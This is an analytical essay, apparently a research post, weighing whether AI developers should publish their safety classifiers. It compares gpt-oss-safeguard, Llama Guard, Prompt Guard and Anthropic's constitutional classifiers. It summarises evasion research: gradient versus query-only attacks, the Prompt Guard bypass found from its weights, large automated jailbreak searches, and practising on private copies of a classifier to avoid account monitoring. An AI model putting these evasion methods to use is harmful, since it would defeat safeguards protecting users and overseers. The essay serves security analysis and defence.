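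Other parts of the system could serve as the key, though none of the obvious ones does so well. The deployer can change the threshold in seconds, but an attack that pushes the score down to 0.05 will get past almost any sensible setting. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer can rewrite the policy text almost as quickly, but an attacker can guess most of it because any sensible policy on weapons forbids roughly the same things. Private training data are much harder to guess but much slower to replace. A company could train several classifiers and choose one at random for each request, so that an attacker would need something that worked on most of them. A developer can also build a secret, replaceable value into the classifier itself, as Google does with a keyed classifier in Gmail.

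Researchers can measure whether any of these works as a key by building attacks with full access to one version of the classifier, changing only the supposed key, and trying the same attacks again. If 80% succeeded before the change and 75% after, the secret part would be protecting very little. If success fell from 80% to 10%, and attackers who had never seen any version also managed about 10%, the secret part would be working as a key.

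### When disclosure favours the defender

Hoepman and Jacobs distinguish a system's security, which depends on how many flaws it has and how serious they are, from its exposure, which is the likelihood of a successful attack. Publishing a program's source code adds no flaws, so at first its security stays the same while its exposure rises. Later, users find and repair flaws, and Hoepman and Jacobs believe this outweighs the early harm. They limit the claim to general-purpose software and warn that different considerations may apply to devices that are hard to update.

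Classifiers fall somewhere between the two. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can correct it and send the correction to everyone, but no one can confidently repair a classifier by editing a few weights by hand. A user can retrain it on new examples, though this takes skill, and the retrained classifier may flag more harmless text than before.

Hoepman and Jacobs note that academics disagree about whether openness should extend from designs to source code, and cite a 2002 paper by the security engineer Ross Anderson. Anderson argued that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, making flaws easier to find helps attackers and defenders equally, so openness matters only where something gives one side an advantage. For classifiers, openness favours attackers because fixes spread slowly and attackers can practise privately without leaving logs, but it favours defenders when many capable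 outsiders test a model that its developer would have tested with a small team.

The law professor Peter Swire has also tried to set out when disclosure helps. His *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004) starts from two clichés that can't both always be right, "no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". Shostack + Friends' blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) describes the resulting model, which rates factors as high or low without putting numbers on them. One factor, L, is how much an attacker learns from each attack. In surveillance, for instance, Swire thinks secrecy helps the eavesdropper a great deal.

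For a hosted classifier, L depends largely on the deployer's choices, such as whether to return scores and how soon to close accounts after blocked attempts. Secrecy helps most when the service reveals little and the deployer is strict about accounts. It helps much less when anyone can submit unlimited text and read the scores, because a patient attacker will learn a lot anyway. Publishing the weights then harms the defender less, though it still lets the attacker work in private.

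Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models private. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later article in which Swire distinguishes the wish to beat competitors from the wish to stop attackers. Park and Park write that AI companies have begun using obscurity arguments to justify keeping their models secret. A developer's claim that its classifier must stay private for safety is therefore weak evidence by itself that secrecy is needed, because the developer would often want to keep it private anyway.

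### Publishing the method and keeping the deployed model

A third view is that a developer can publish its method, or a general-purpose classifier, without releasing the version that guards its own products. Anthropic has described how it builds constitutional classifiers but has not released them, and OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard but kept Safety Reasoner private. McKenzie and colleagues similarly advise keeping production filters separate from public models.

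Kerckhoffs's rule allows an owner to keep a system secret, at least as the security researcher Steve Bellovin reads it. The Citizendium wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes Bellovin's remark that Kerckhoffs said neither "publish everything" nor "keep everything secret", but that a system should remain secure if the enemy gets a copy. An owner can meet that standard without handing out copies. The dissenters in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote held much the same position.

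Whether a company obeys the rule depends on what would happen if its private weights leaked. If its testers have attacked the system with full access to the weights, and the main model's refusals, the monitoring and the other classifiers were enough to contain the damage, then secrecy is an extra obstacle and the company obeys the rule. If the system is safe only because attackers haven't seen the weights, the company is relying on obscurity, no matter how much it has published about its methods.

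Outsiders usually can't tell which of these is true. Cunningham and colleagues' testers made hundreds of thousands of queries against Anthropic's classifiers, but they didn't have the weights, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would hold up if the weights were stolen. A developer could answer the question by repeating the test with white-box access and reporting the success rate. It could also keep a second classifier in reserve, trained on different data, so that stolen weights would be somewhat easier to replace.

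Kerckhoffs's worry about leaks applies less to a hosted classifier than to an army's codebook. He wrote his requirements for a system that commanders throughout an army would use indefinitely, and he thought many ingenious schemes were good enough for a few people exchanging letters for a short time. A classifier that one company runs in its own data centres and replaces every few months is closer to the letter-writers' situation. Once thousands of companies have installed a classifier, keeping it secret is hardly possible, and the situation is closer to the army's.

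Under the third view, a developer that publishes a general model hopes outsiders will find flaws that its private version shares, because those reports help it most. But an attacker who finds such a flaw can use it too. Making the private model less like the public one reduces this danger but also makes outsiders' reports less useful. How much the developer gains therefore depends on whether it can test each report against its private model and fix any flaw before attackers exploit it.

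## Why developers publish safety classifiers, and what publication has returned

gpt-oss-safeguard is the clearest case of a developer publishing a general classifier while keeping its own private. When OpenAI released the two models on 29 October 2025, it called them a research preview and said that, besides sharing its method, it wanted feedback from researchers and safety specialists so that it could improve them. Its examples of possible users are a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to screen out fake reviews. OpenAI expects the models to be most useful against new kinds of harm, and to companies with too few labelled examples to train a classifier of their own.

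OpenAI prepared the release over several months with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a $27 million nonprofit. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST in February 2025 so that smaller platforms wouldn't each have to build moderation tools from scratch.

The nonprofit ROOST argues in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that closed systems concentrate risk, though a widely copied open one does too, and that organisations should be able to apply their own rules instead of OpenAI's. ROOST also counts it as an advantage that nobody can withdraw the model, so a small platform can build on it without worrying that OpenAI will discontinue it or raise the price.

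### How close the published model is to OpenAI's own

ROOST described gpt-oss-safeguard as a model "currently used in some of the most consequential products for safety". If that were literally true, any attacker could download the filter that guards ChatGPT. OpenAI's own wording is more cautious: the published models implement an approach that it developed in its private Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) supports the cautious version, because it lists Safety Reasoner separately, with different scores:

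| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (private) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking (private) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first column comes from an internal test in which OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The scores therefore understate accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but if there were five and mistakes on each were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean getting each policy right about 86% of the time.

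The public and private models have almost identical F1 scores on the 2022 set, but two classifiers can have the same score and make different mistakes. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore tell from these scores how many mistakes the models share. OpenAI has both models and could measure how often attacks transfer from one to the other, but its report contains no such test.

### What OpenAI tested before publishing

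OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't test resistance to evasion. Its accuracy tests use texts that nobody had altered to fool the classifier being tested, and its safety tests mostly measure what happens if someone uses the model as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI also considered whether the weights could help someone with biological or cyber attacks, and decided that its earlier worst-case estimates for the gpt-oss models still applied because it had added no training data on those subjects.

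One safety test of gpt-oss-safeguard put known jailbreaks into harmful requests and checked whether the model answered safely. The larger model did about as well as the gpt-oss model it came from, and the smaller one did 1 to 5 points worse. OpenAI says this matters less because it recommends the models only for internal use. That is reasonable for a chatbot test, but outsiders write much of the text a classifier reads, and some of them want to fool it.

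The closest thing to an evasion test is a set of checks on conflicting instructions. OpenAI trained the models to follow a system message, which the deployer writes, over a user's message. In one check, the system message instructed the model not to say "access granted" and the user tried to make it say so. The larger safeguard model withheld the phrase 72.8% of the time, compared with 78.0% for ordinary gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller one withheld it 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b. The safeguard models did worse on most of these checks, and OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why.

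A deployer typically puts the policy in the system message and the text to be judged in the user message, so an attacker writes from the same position as the user in this check. The results suggest that the attack Nolan described, in which a prompt makes the classifier ignore its policy, might work more often on gpt-oss-safeguard than on the model it came from. OpenAI ran the checks in a chat setting with no policy to apply, so this evidence is only suggestive.

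### Reasons other than feedback

Meta started publishing safety classifiers in December 2023 with Llama Guard. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers. It had advised anyone building on its Llama models to check all inputs and outputs, and Llama Guard gave them a ready-made way to do it. Meta also published the training method and hoped developers would adapt the classifier to their own needs.

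Meta publishes the weights of its main Llama models too, so someone who wants harmful text from Llama can download the model and run it without any filter. Llama Guard protects a company from customers who can reach the model only through that company's service. An attacker who bypasses it may embarrass the company, or reach children who use its app, but learns nothing they couldn't have obtained from the unfiltered model.

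Cost and size also matter. Meta offers Llama Prompt Guard 2, its current filter for attempts to manipulate a chatbot, with either 86 million or 22 million parameters. The smaller version is for developers with limited computing resources. A company that runs a classifier on its own computers also doesn't have to send its users' messages to anyone else. That privacy might be expected to be a selling point, but OpenAI and ROOST say little or nothing about it in their announcements.

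Of the publishers, Meta mentions evasion most directly. Its *Prompt Guard 86M* model card, for the first version of the filter, says that the model isn't immune to attackers who adapt to it and that, because the release is open, they may build attacks designed to mislead it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't discuss this, although it does say that a classifier should be one layer among several. Using several layers limits the damage when an attacker gets past the classifier, but it doesn't answer Krueger's objection that publication makes evasion easier.

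### Why Anthropic keeps its classifiers private

Sharma and colleagues describe how they trained Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and print the lists of permitted and forbidden content, but say they left out "certain details to preserve system security". The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, is redacted. Anthropic says the full text includes company secrets, preliminary analyses and "information that could enable threat actors".

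None of these documents gives a reason for keeping the classifiers' weights in particular private, but two reasons are easy to infer. One is that the classifiers are Claude models, so publishing them would give away slightly altered versions of commercial models. Cunningham and colleagues made their exchange classifier by training Claude Haiku 3.5 further, and a later version from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic protects its models' weights with more than 100 security controls, because anyone who stole them could run the models without safeguards. OpenAI didn't have this problem with gpt-oss-safeguard, since it built the models on weights that were already public.

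The newest system also includes a probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal activity as it writes. The probe's weights would be useless to other developers, who can't connect them to Claude.

The other reason is that Anthropic's safety case depends on attackers having to use its service. Anthropic expects a highly effective jailbreak that works across a whole subject and is easy to find online to be available on at most about one day in every five to ten. That estimate depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long Anthropic takes to notice and fix them. If one appeared every 30 days and lasted 3 days, it would be available one day in ten. If attackers with the weights found one every 10 days and the fix still took 3 days, it would be available three days in ten.

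Anthropic can repair a classifier quickly. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system, it trained a classifier on variations of the first half and tested it on the second half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and checking took one or two hours, though deploying a new classifier can take days. On one set of difficult but harmless science questions, the false-alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Both halves came from the same testing programme, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would.

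Anthropic pays for outside testing of its classifiers. In its first programme, it invited 405 people to attack a prototype using only queries and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted 183 active participants, who together spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and none found such a jailbreak. One report looked like a success at first, but it resulted from a mistake in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Someone testing only the downloaded weights couldn't have found that mistake, because it wasn't in the classifier.

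The defence did less well in a public challenge in February 2025, when 339 people got past the classifiers on at least one of eight questions, in more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Four got past them on all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a single strategy throughout. It paid the four $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour the whole group spent. The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants got automatic feedback on how detailed their answers were, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week.

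Anthropic later offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for each such jailbreak. In January 2026, it reported that testers had found only one serious weakness in its newest system in 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours.

Results like these can miss flaws that a more capable attacker would find. Paid testers made 569,000 queries to an intermediate version of the system without finding a single attack that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

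Without the weights, outsiders also have to rely largely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic acknowledges in the safeguards report, for example, that the classifiers in service are smaller than those attacked in the public challenge and may be less robust. With a published classifier, anyone can run the same file that a company has deployed.

### What independent testers have found

Publication has let independent testers compare classifiers from different developers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten published classifiers from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Ai2 on 1,445 prompts, using one data-centre chip. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study. The accuracy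 of the smaller of the two Granite Guardian models fell by only 6.5 points.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts in training. That is plausible, but the new prompts also differed in style. Most of them presented a harmful request as business or research, which could make them harder to classify even for a guard that had memorised nothing. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to write new prompts in the style of the public ones.

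In the same study, the Llama Guard models caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of the harmful prompts and let through nearly all the harmless ones. This may be partly because they look for specific categories of harm, and many jailbreak prompts in public collections are templates that don't yet contain a harmful request.

Young's most surprising finding was that two guards, from NVIDIA and IBM, sometimes answered a harmful prompt instead of judging it. A hosted service might never reveal this, since it could discard any output that wasn't a verdict. Having the models also let Young run five of them on every prompt with seven instruction formats, about 50,000 runs, with no provider that could object or change a model midway.

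Much of this work didn't strictly need the weights, because Young treated the guards as black boxes and compared their verdicts with the correct answers. *AdaGuard* (2026) compares hosted models such as GPT-5.2 with downloaded ones on the same examples. On one test of user-written policies, Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version caught 2.25% of the violations and GPT-5.2 caught 74.91%. Qwen3Guard learned a fixed policy in training, so it was unlikely to do well, but a company that hoped to adapt it by adding its own rules would want to know this result. The weights matter more for work like that of Ding and colleagues, who needed the models' raw scores to fit new thresholds.

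Outsiders have also checked whether gpt-oss-safeguard improves on the model OpenAI built it from. In *CourtGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.82 on average across eight test sets, and ordinary gpt-oss-20b scored 0.83 when prompted to act as a judge. OpenAI found an 11.5-point advantage for its safeguard model on the multi-policy test. Both results could be right, because applying several policies at once is harder and closer to what OpenAI trained the model for. But a company with one simple policy may gain little from the specialised version.

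The choice of policy text makes such comparisons less certain. OpenAI supplied no default policy with gpt-oss-safeguard, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write its own to include the model in its comparison. A low score could come from the model or from the tester's wording, and two studies may disagree only because they used different policies.

These studies help deployers decide which guard to choose and which claims to doubt, which is a benefit of publication. They don't show that outsiders with the weights find more flaws than outsiders paid to attack a closed system. Young worked alone and spent very little, while Anthropic's testers worked for thousands of hours and were looking for different things. Young's prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas Anthropic's testers adapted to each refusal.

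### Who has adopted the published models

The best public record of a company or charity trying out gpt-oss-safeguard comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. According to *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, an early 2026 entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, the engineers wanted to filter spam and abuse before it reached volunteer moderators. They ran the smaller model on a single chip in their own data centre, where it judged a short message in about a second. They planned to test it on material that Wikipedia's administrators had already removed from view. Running the model in-house lets Wikimedia keep such material on its own servers, although the engineers don't give this as their reason.

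The trial also shows how much work remains after the download. The server software that ROOST provides crashed, and an engineer had to replace part of it. Colleagues had to turn Wikipedia's guidelines into a policy before the team could build a prototype. The team also noticed that OpenAI had tested the model in 14 languages only in a chat setting, not as a classifier, which is a problem for a site with editions in hundreds of languages. By the end of the entry, the model was running in an experimental part of Wikimedia's system, and some users were testing it. Wikimedia still had to validate it, test it under heavy load and put it into production.

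Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro also tested gpt-oss-safeguard before its release, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them later used it. The August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists 5,595 downloads in a month for the larger model, which is low for a model from OpenAI. The smaller model is cheaper to run and may well be more popular.

Writing a policy was an obstacle for other developers too. In March 2026, OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful ideas about body image (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). The charity Common Sense Media, which helped write them, said that developers had often been starting from scratch. Another partner, everyone.ai, later wrote its own policy about teenagers becoming too reliant on chatbots, a small but documented example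 of outsiders adding to a published classifier.

OpenAI says the policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones, so here too it published a general version and kept its own private. The ready-made policies help attackers, who no longer have to guess the policy of a company that copied OpenAI's text. OpenAI encourages developers to adapt the policies, which makes them harder to guess.

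### Repairs, and whether users install them

Meta's Prompt Guard is the best example of a published classifier that its developer repaired. After outsiders found a flaw in the first version, Meta released Prompt Guard 2. According to Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the company trained the new version partly on data from its own attacks on earlier versions, adjusted the training to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, and changed how the model splits text into tokens to make attacks on that step harder. Publication probably led to the repair, but Meta doesn't say which report, if any, prompted the change to token splitting.

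Meta tells developers to move to the new version of Prompt Guard, but many evidently haven't. In September 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed 4,494,080 downloads for the old version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, roughly 800 times the figure for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard. The site's counts normally cover about a month.

Most of those downloads are probably automatic. A company whose test servers download the model 50 times a day would account for 1,500 downloads a month, and 3,000 such companies would account for the whole total. The count can't show what share of Prompt Guard's users has moved to the new version. But software that downloads the old model automatically will keep doing so until somebody changes it, and the people who run it may not know there is anything to change.

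## Evading a classifier with its weights and without them

Krueger objects that publishing a classifier makes it easier to bypass. Researchers could test this by attacking the same classifier once with queries alone and once with the weights, on the same budget. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this test. Some studies give the attacker only queries, others give only the weights, and the few that test both also change something else.

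### What queries alone achieve

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. Four were classifiers that detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI have published weights, while Google's Model Armor is closed.

The researchers ran the same automated search against all four classifiers. A language model wrote an attack, received the classifier's verdict and confidence score, and tried to improve the attack, with at most 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios. The search did not use the weights, even where they were public. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the attacks, it succeeded in 94% of scenarios against Prompt Guard, 90% against Protect AI's detector, 90% against Model Armor and 71% against PIGuard.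 With no classifier, it succeeded in every scenario.

An attacker who also had Prompt Guard's weights could therefore have gained at most 6 percentage points in this test, and one who had PIGuard's at most 29. Model Armor did about as well as the open classifiers, but a single closed product is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy.

These success rates describe the whole system, because an attack succeeded only if the agent both received the hidden instruction and carried it out. When OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was the agent, the search succeeded 75% of the time with or without Prompt Guard. PIGuard lowered that to 49%, but it also reduced the number of legitimate tasks agents completed by more than most companies would accept. Gemini completed 74% of its legitimate tasks with no classifier and 39% with PIGuard. If a company loosened PIGuard so that its agent could complete more tasks, attacks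 would probably become easier too.

Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient attack on only one of the twelve defences. That defence adds a specially chosen instruction to every prompt and isn't a classifier. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, and a method that learned from the model's scores without gradients succeeded 98%. With both rates so close to 100%, a difference between the methods would be hard to detect.

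### The same target with gradients and without

The closest thing to a paired comparison is *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024), which attacked chatbots protected by a guard that reads their answers. The search repeatedly altered a piece of text and kept whichever version the guard scored as least harmful. In one arm, gradients suggested the alterations, and in the other, the search picked them at random. The two arms were otherwise the same.

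The attack has twelve results with gradients and twelve without, from three chatbots, two guards and two sets of prompts. It succeeded 65% of the time on average with gradients and 64% without them. The attack with gradients did better in six of the twelve comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. The largest gap in favour of gradients was 22 points (95% against 73%), and the largest against them was 12 points.

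The twelve pairs are not fully independent. The method prepares an attack on a guard and can then reuse it with every chatbot behind that guard, so one lucky search could raise several results at once. Gradients averaged about 7 points ahead on one guard and 5 points behind on the other, Vicuna-33B, but luck in a few searches could easily explain these differences.

Both attackers also saw the guard's exact scores. The experiment suggests that gradients add little for someone who already has those scores, but it didn't test an attacker who gets only verdicts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reported a similar result for attacks on an agent's main model, one of Alibaba's Qwen models, rather than a classifier. Choosing replacement words at random worked about as well as choosing them by gradient, and sometimes better.

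*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) suggests, by contrast, that weights help attackers evade the HarmBench classifier, a purpose-built model that researchers use to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. A gradient attack, which requires the weights, made the classifier pass 21 of 30 harmful answers that it had confidently caught (70%). A search guided only by the classifier's score succeeded on 1 of 15 (6.7%).

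This 63-point gap overstates the value of the weights, because the score-guided search could only pick from a fixed list of harmless additions, while the gradient attack could use any 20 tokens. Gao leaves testing an unrestricted attack without the weights to future work. The samples are also small, and the gradient attack's 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 86%.

Gao checked that the answers were still harmful after the attacks. Two people independently labelled 80 of the answers that had fooled a classifier or another judge, and after settling five disagreements, they agreed that all 80 still contained the harmful content. On a live system, though, the attacker would have to get the chatbot to write the extra 20 tokens, since a user doesn't control what the output classifier reads.

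The two results may differ because the attacks had different targets. Gao also tested three general chat models instructed to act as judges. Simple changes that left the harmful text untouched fooled these models between 57% and 100% of the time, but fooled the HarmBench classifier only 3.4% of the time. Vicuna-33B is also a general chat model. If almost any attack fools a target, random search will find a weakness about as often as gradients do. Gradients may matter more against a classifier that resists simple attacks.

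Two other studies fit this explanation, though neither tested attacks both with and without the weights. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that a random search guided by scores did hardly any better against Llama Guard than the original jailbreak prompts. The paper proposes a competing guard, so its researchers had no obvious reason to make Llama Guard look strong. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, used gradients to attack Llama Guard 2 and succeeded 80.5% of the time on 2,000 statements about minority groups.

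For their only comparison without Llama Guard's weights, Furniturewala and Zubiaga reused attacks made for four smaller classifiers. Attacks from the two trained on the same collection of statements worked 8% to 15% of the time, and attacks from the two trained on Wikipedia comments worked 1.8% to 3.1% of the time. The 8% to 15% covers both harmful and harmless statements, and on the harmful ones alone the rate was 31% to 42%. The 80.5% also appears to include harmless statements that the classifier began to flag, so it isn't a pure evasion rate.

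Some experiments develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed target. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (2025) did this against Azure Prompt Shield, and McKenzie and colleagues did it against their own pipeline. These experiments can't fill the gap either, because the attacker never has the target's own weights.

Query-only searches have also evaded closed classifiers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in 2026 that an automated search got past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers with about 660,000 queries costing $330, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries costing $210.

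| Study | Target | Attacker's access | Sample | Budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Prompt Guard | Verdicts and scores | 80 scenarios with each of 4 agents | 800 queries per scenario | 75–99% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Protect AI detector | Verdicts and scores | Same | Same | 81–94% |
| Nasr and colleagues | PIGuard | Verdicts and scores | Same | Same | 49–71% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Model Armor (closed) | Verdicts and scores | Same | Same | 56–90% |
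| Mangaokar and colleagues | Two guards | Scores and gradients | 12 tests, six of them with 100 prompts | Same search in both arms | 65% on average |
| Mangaokar and colleagues | Same two guards | Scores only | Same | Same | 64% on average |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | Weights | 30 answers | 50 steps of 32 candidates | 70% |
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | Scores only | 15 answers | A fixed list of additions | 6.7% |
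| Furniturewala and Zubiaga | Llama Guard 2 | Weights | 2,000 statements | – | 80.5% |
| Furniturewala and Zubiaga | Llama Guard 2 | None (reused attacks) | Attacks made for four other classifiers | – | 8–15% for two of them, 1.8–3.1% for the other two |
| UK AISI | Constitutional classifiers (closed) | Verdicts only | Unseen biology questions | 660,000 queries, $330 | Average answer score of 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting |
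| UK AISI | GPT-5 input classifier (closed) | Verdicts only | Unseen biology questions | 800,000 queries, $210 | Average answer score of 75.6% |

UK AISI's scores measure how much of the required technical detail the answers contained, so they aren't comparable with the success rates above. No published attack on either closed classifier used its weights.

### The flaw in Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard shows another way weights can help attackers, without using gradients. Meta released the first version with Llama 3.1, dated 23 July 2024. Six days later, the security company Robust Intelligence published a simple way to bypass it in *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024). According to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, Robust Intelligence had reported the flaw to Meta the week before, and somebody had also raised it on the public page where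 Meta hosts the Llama code.

They found it by comparing Prompt Guard's weights with those of the small public Microsoft language model that Meta had fine-tuned to build the classifier. Cisco, which now owns Robust Intelligence, describes the comparison in *Bypassing Meta's Llama Classifier*, a later copy of the post. Meta's training had left one part of the model almost unchanged, which suggested a kind of text that the classifier had never learned to judge.

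Prompt Guard caught all 450 harmful prompts in the researchers' test, but passed 449 of them once the researchers had altered them. The alteration is mechanical and the same for every prompt, so anyone who has read about it can use it without the weights, practice queries or any knowledge of machine learning. Cisco gives examples of chatbots still understanding altered prompts. However, the 449 figure covers only the classifier's verdicts, not how often a chatbot would have done what the prompts asked.

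Somebody could probably have found the flaw quickly with queries alone. The change is simple enough that a patient tester might have stumbled on it in an afternoon, and one success would have been reason enough to try it on other prompts. With the weights, the researchers knew where to look, which saved them some guessing. The weights may also be the reason anybody looked in the first week.

Cisco says Meta acknowledged the flaw and fixed it, but doesn't say how. Meta documents a new way of splitting text into tokens that closely matches the reported flaw, but it came with Prompt Guard 2, whose model card dates from April 2025, about nine months after the report. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* explains that this version also replaces the separate labels for injections and jailbreaks with a single "malicious" label.

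The new version resists that trick better, but attackers can still get around it with queries. In a public competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people attacked agents on the same task with and without Prompt Guard 2. For five of the six agents, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the classifier in place. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% succeeded with it and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who attempted which challenge and how hard they tried, but the results still show little sign that the classifier protected the agents.

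Meta recommends that companies train Prompt Guard 2 further on their own data, which would give each company a private variant. The same kind of training might not have removed the 2024 flaw from the original Prompt Guard, however. Meta's own training had barely altered the part of the model that contained the flaw, and a company's smaller round of training on ordinary examples would probably have left it unchanged too.

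### What the weights save

An attacker who would succeed with or without the weights may still prefer to have them, mainly to avoid monitoring. UK AISI developed and ran its attack on the GPT-5 classifier from accounts that were exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably get ordinary accounts closed. If the service flagged half of the 800,000 queries and closed each account after 20 flags, the attacker would need 20,000 accounts. With the weights, they could practise privately and would need only a few.

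UK AISI recommends that developers watch for suspicious patterns across many requests, because checking each request separately is a poor defence against this kind of search. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier can run the search on that copy, so the developer never sees most of the pattern.

The weights save an attacker far fewer queries when the classifier is weak. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, successful attacks on the four classifiers took a median of 21 to 93 queries, depending on the classifier and the agent. That is few enough that an attacker has little reason to download Prompt Guard to avoid them, and a company that reviews its logs once a week would learn of the attack too late.

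Having the weights would save an attacker little money. UK AISI spent $330 and $210 on queries, which is the most that a free private copy of the classifier could have saved, and the attacker would have to pay for computing instead. The search that McKenzie and colleagues ran on their own hardware, against a different target, cost about $1,000.

Having the weights could save attackers the most in time and skill, though the evidence is indirect. UK AISI's method took months of research, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. It was difficult partly because UK AISI could see only the classifiers' verdicts. Most earlier attack methods need scores, gradients or written feedback, according to UK AISI, and random search failed entirely even against basic classifiers. An attacker with the weights could have started with existing methods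 on the first day. It is unknown whether those methods would have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, whose designers aimed to stop less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets.

Gao's experiment suggests that a gradient attack now requires few resources. It ran on a single free data-centre chip, and an AI coding assistant wrote and ran the code under Gao's direction. Successful attacks took an average of 21.4 steps of 32 candidates each. Including the nine failures, the attack tested about 1,400 candidates per success. Gao's search budget was far below the standard one for this method, so 70% probably understates how often the method can succeed. But HarmBench's classifier dates from 2024 and is meant for grading research experiments, so a guard that a company has hardened against attack might hold up better.

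### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Some security researchers doubt that gradients matter much outside the laboratory, because real attackers have easier methods that work. Nasr and colleagues lean towards this view. They argue that breaking a language model's defences is more like ordinary computer hacking, where a skilled person usually finds the way in, than like attacking an image classifier, where a simple gradient program beats any human.

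Their competition supports this. It offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 people, who worked through a web page without weights, gradients or scores. In each of the 29 scenarios where people could be compared with the automated search, at least one person succeeded, and the fastest needed as few as 50 queries. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios after 800 queries. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them may have attempted a scenario that the search attempted once. Among the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

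An attacker may need fewer than 50 queries. Young submitted 145 new prompts, 135 of them harmful, once to each guard. Nobody had optimised these prompts against Qwen3Guard, with or without its weights, yet it classified only 49 of them (33.8%) correctly. It therefore missed at least 86 of the 135 harmful prompts (64%), or 71% if it got the ten harmless prompts right.

Meta made a similar bet when it published the first Prompt Guard, expecting "less motivated attackers" to fall back on common techniques, which the classifier had learned to recognise. This is a sensible way to defend a small company's chatbot against nuisance attacks, but it is less reassuring once someone publishes a simple bypass, because the bypass then becomes a common technique too.

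This evidence comes from competition entrants and researchers, who want prizes or results and have little reason to worry about the police, so it doesn't show how criminals behave. People who break into real systems seldom publish their methods, and the claim that they avoid gradients rests partly on the absence of known cases. Gradient use would be especially hard to detect if an attacker practised on a private copy of the classifier.

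The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because an attacker can use the weights without computing a gradient. Robust Intelligence, for example, only compared two sets of numbers. Someone who can only run a downloaded model can still test prompts on it by hand.

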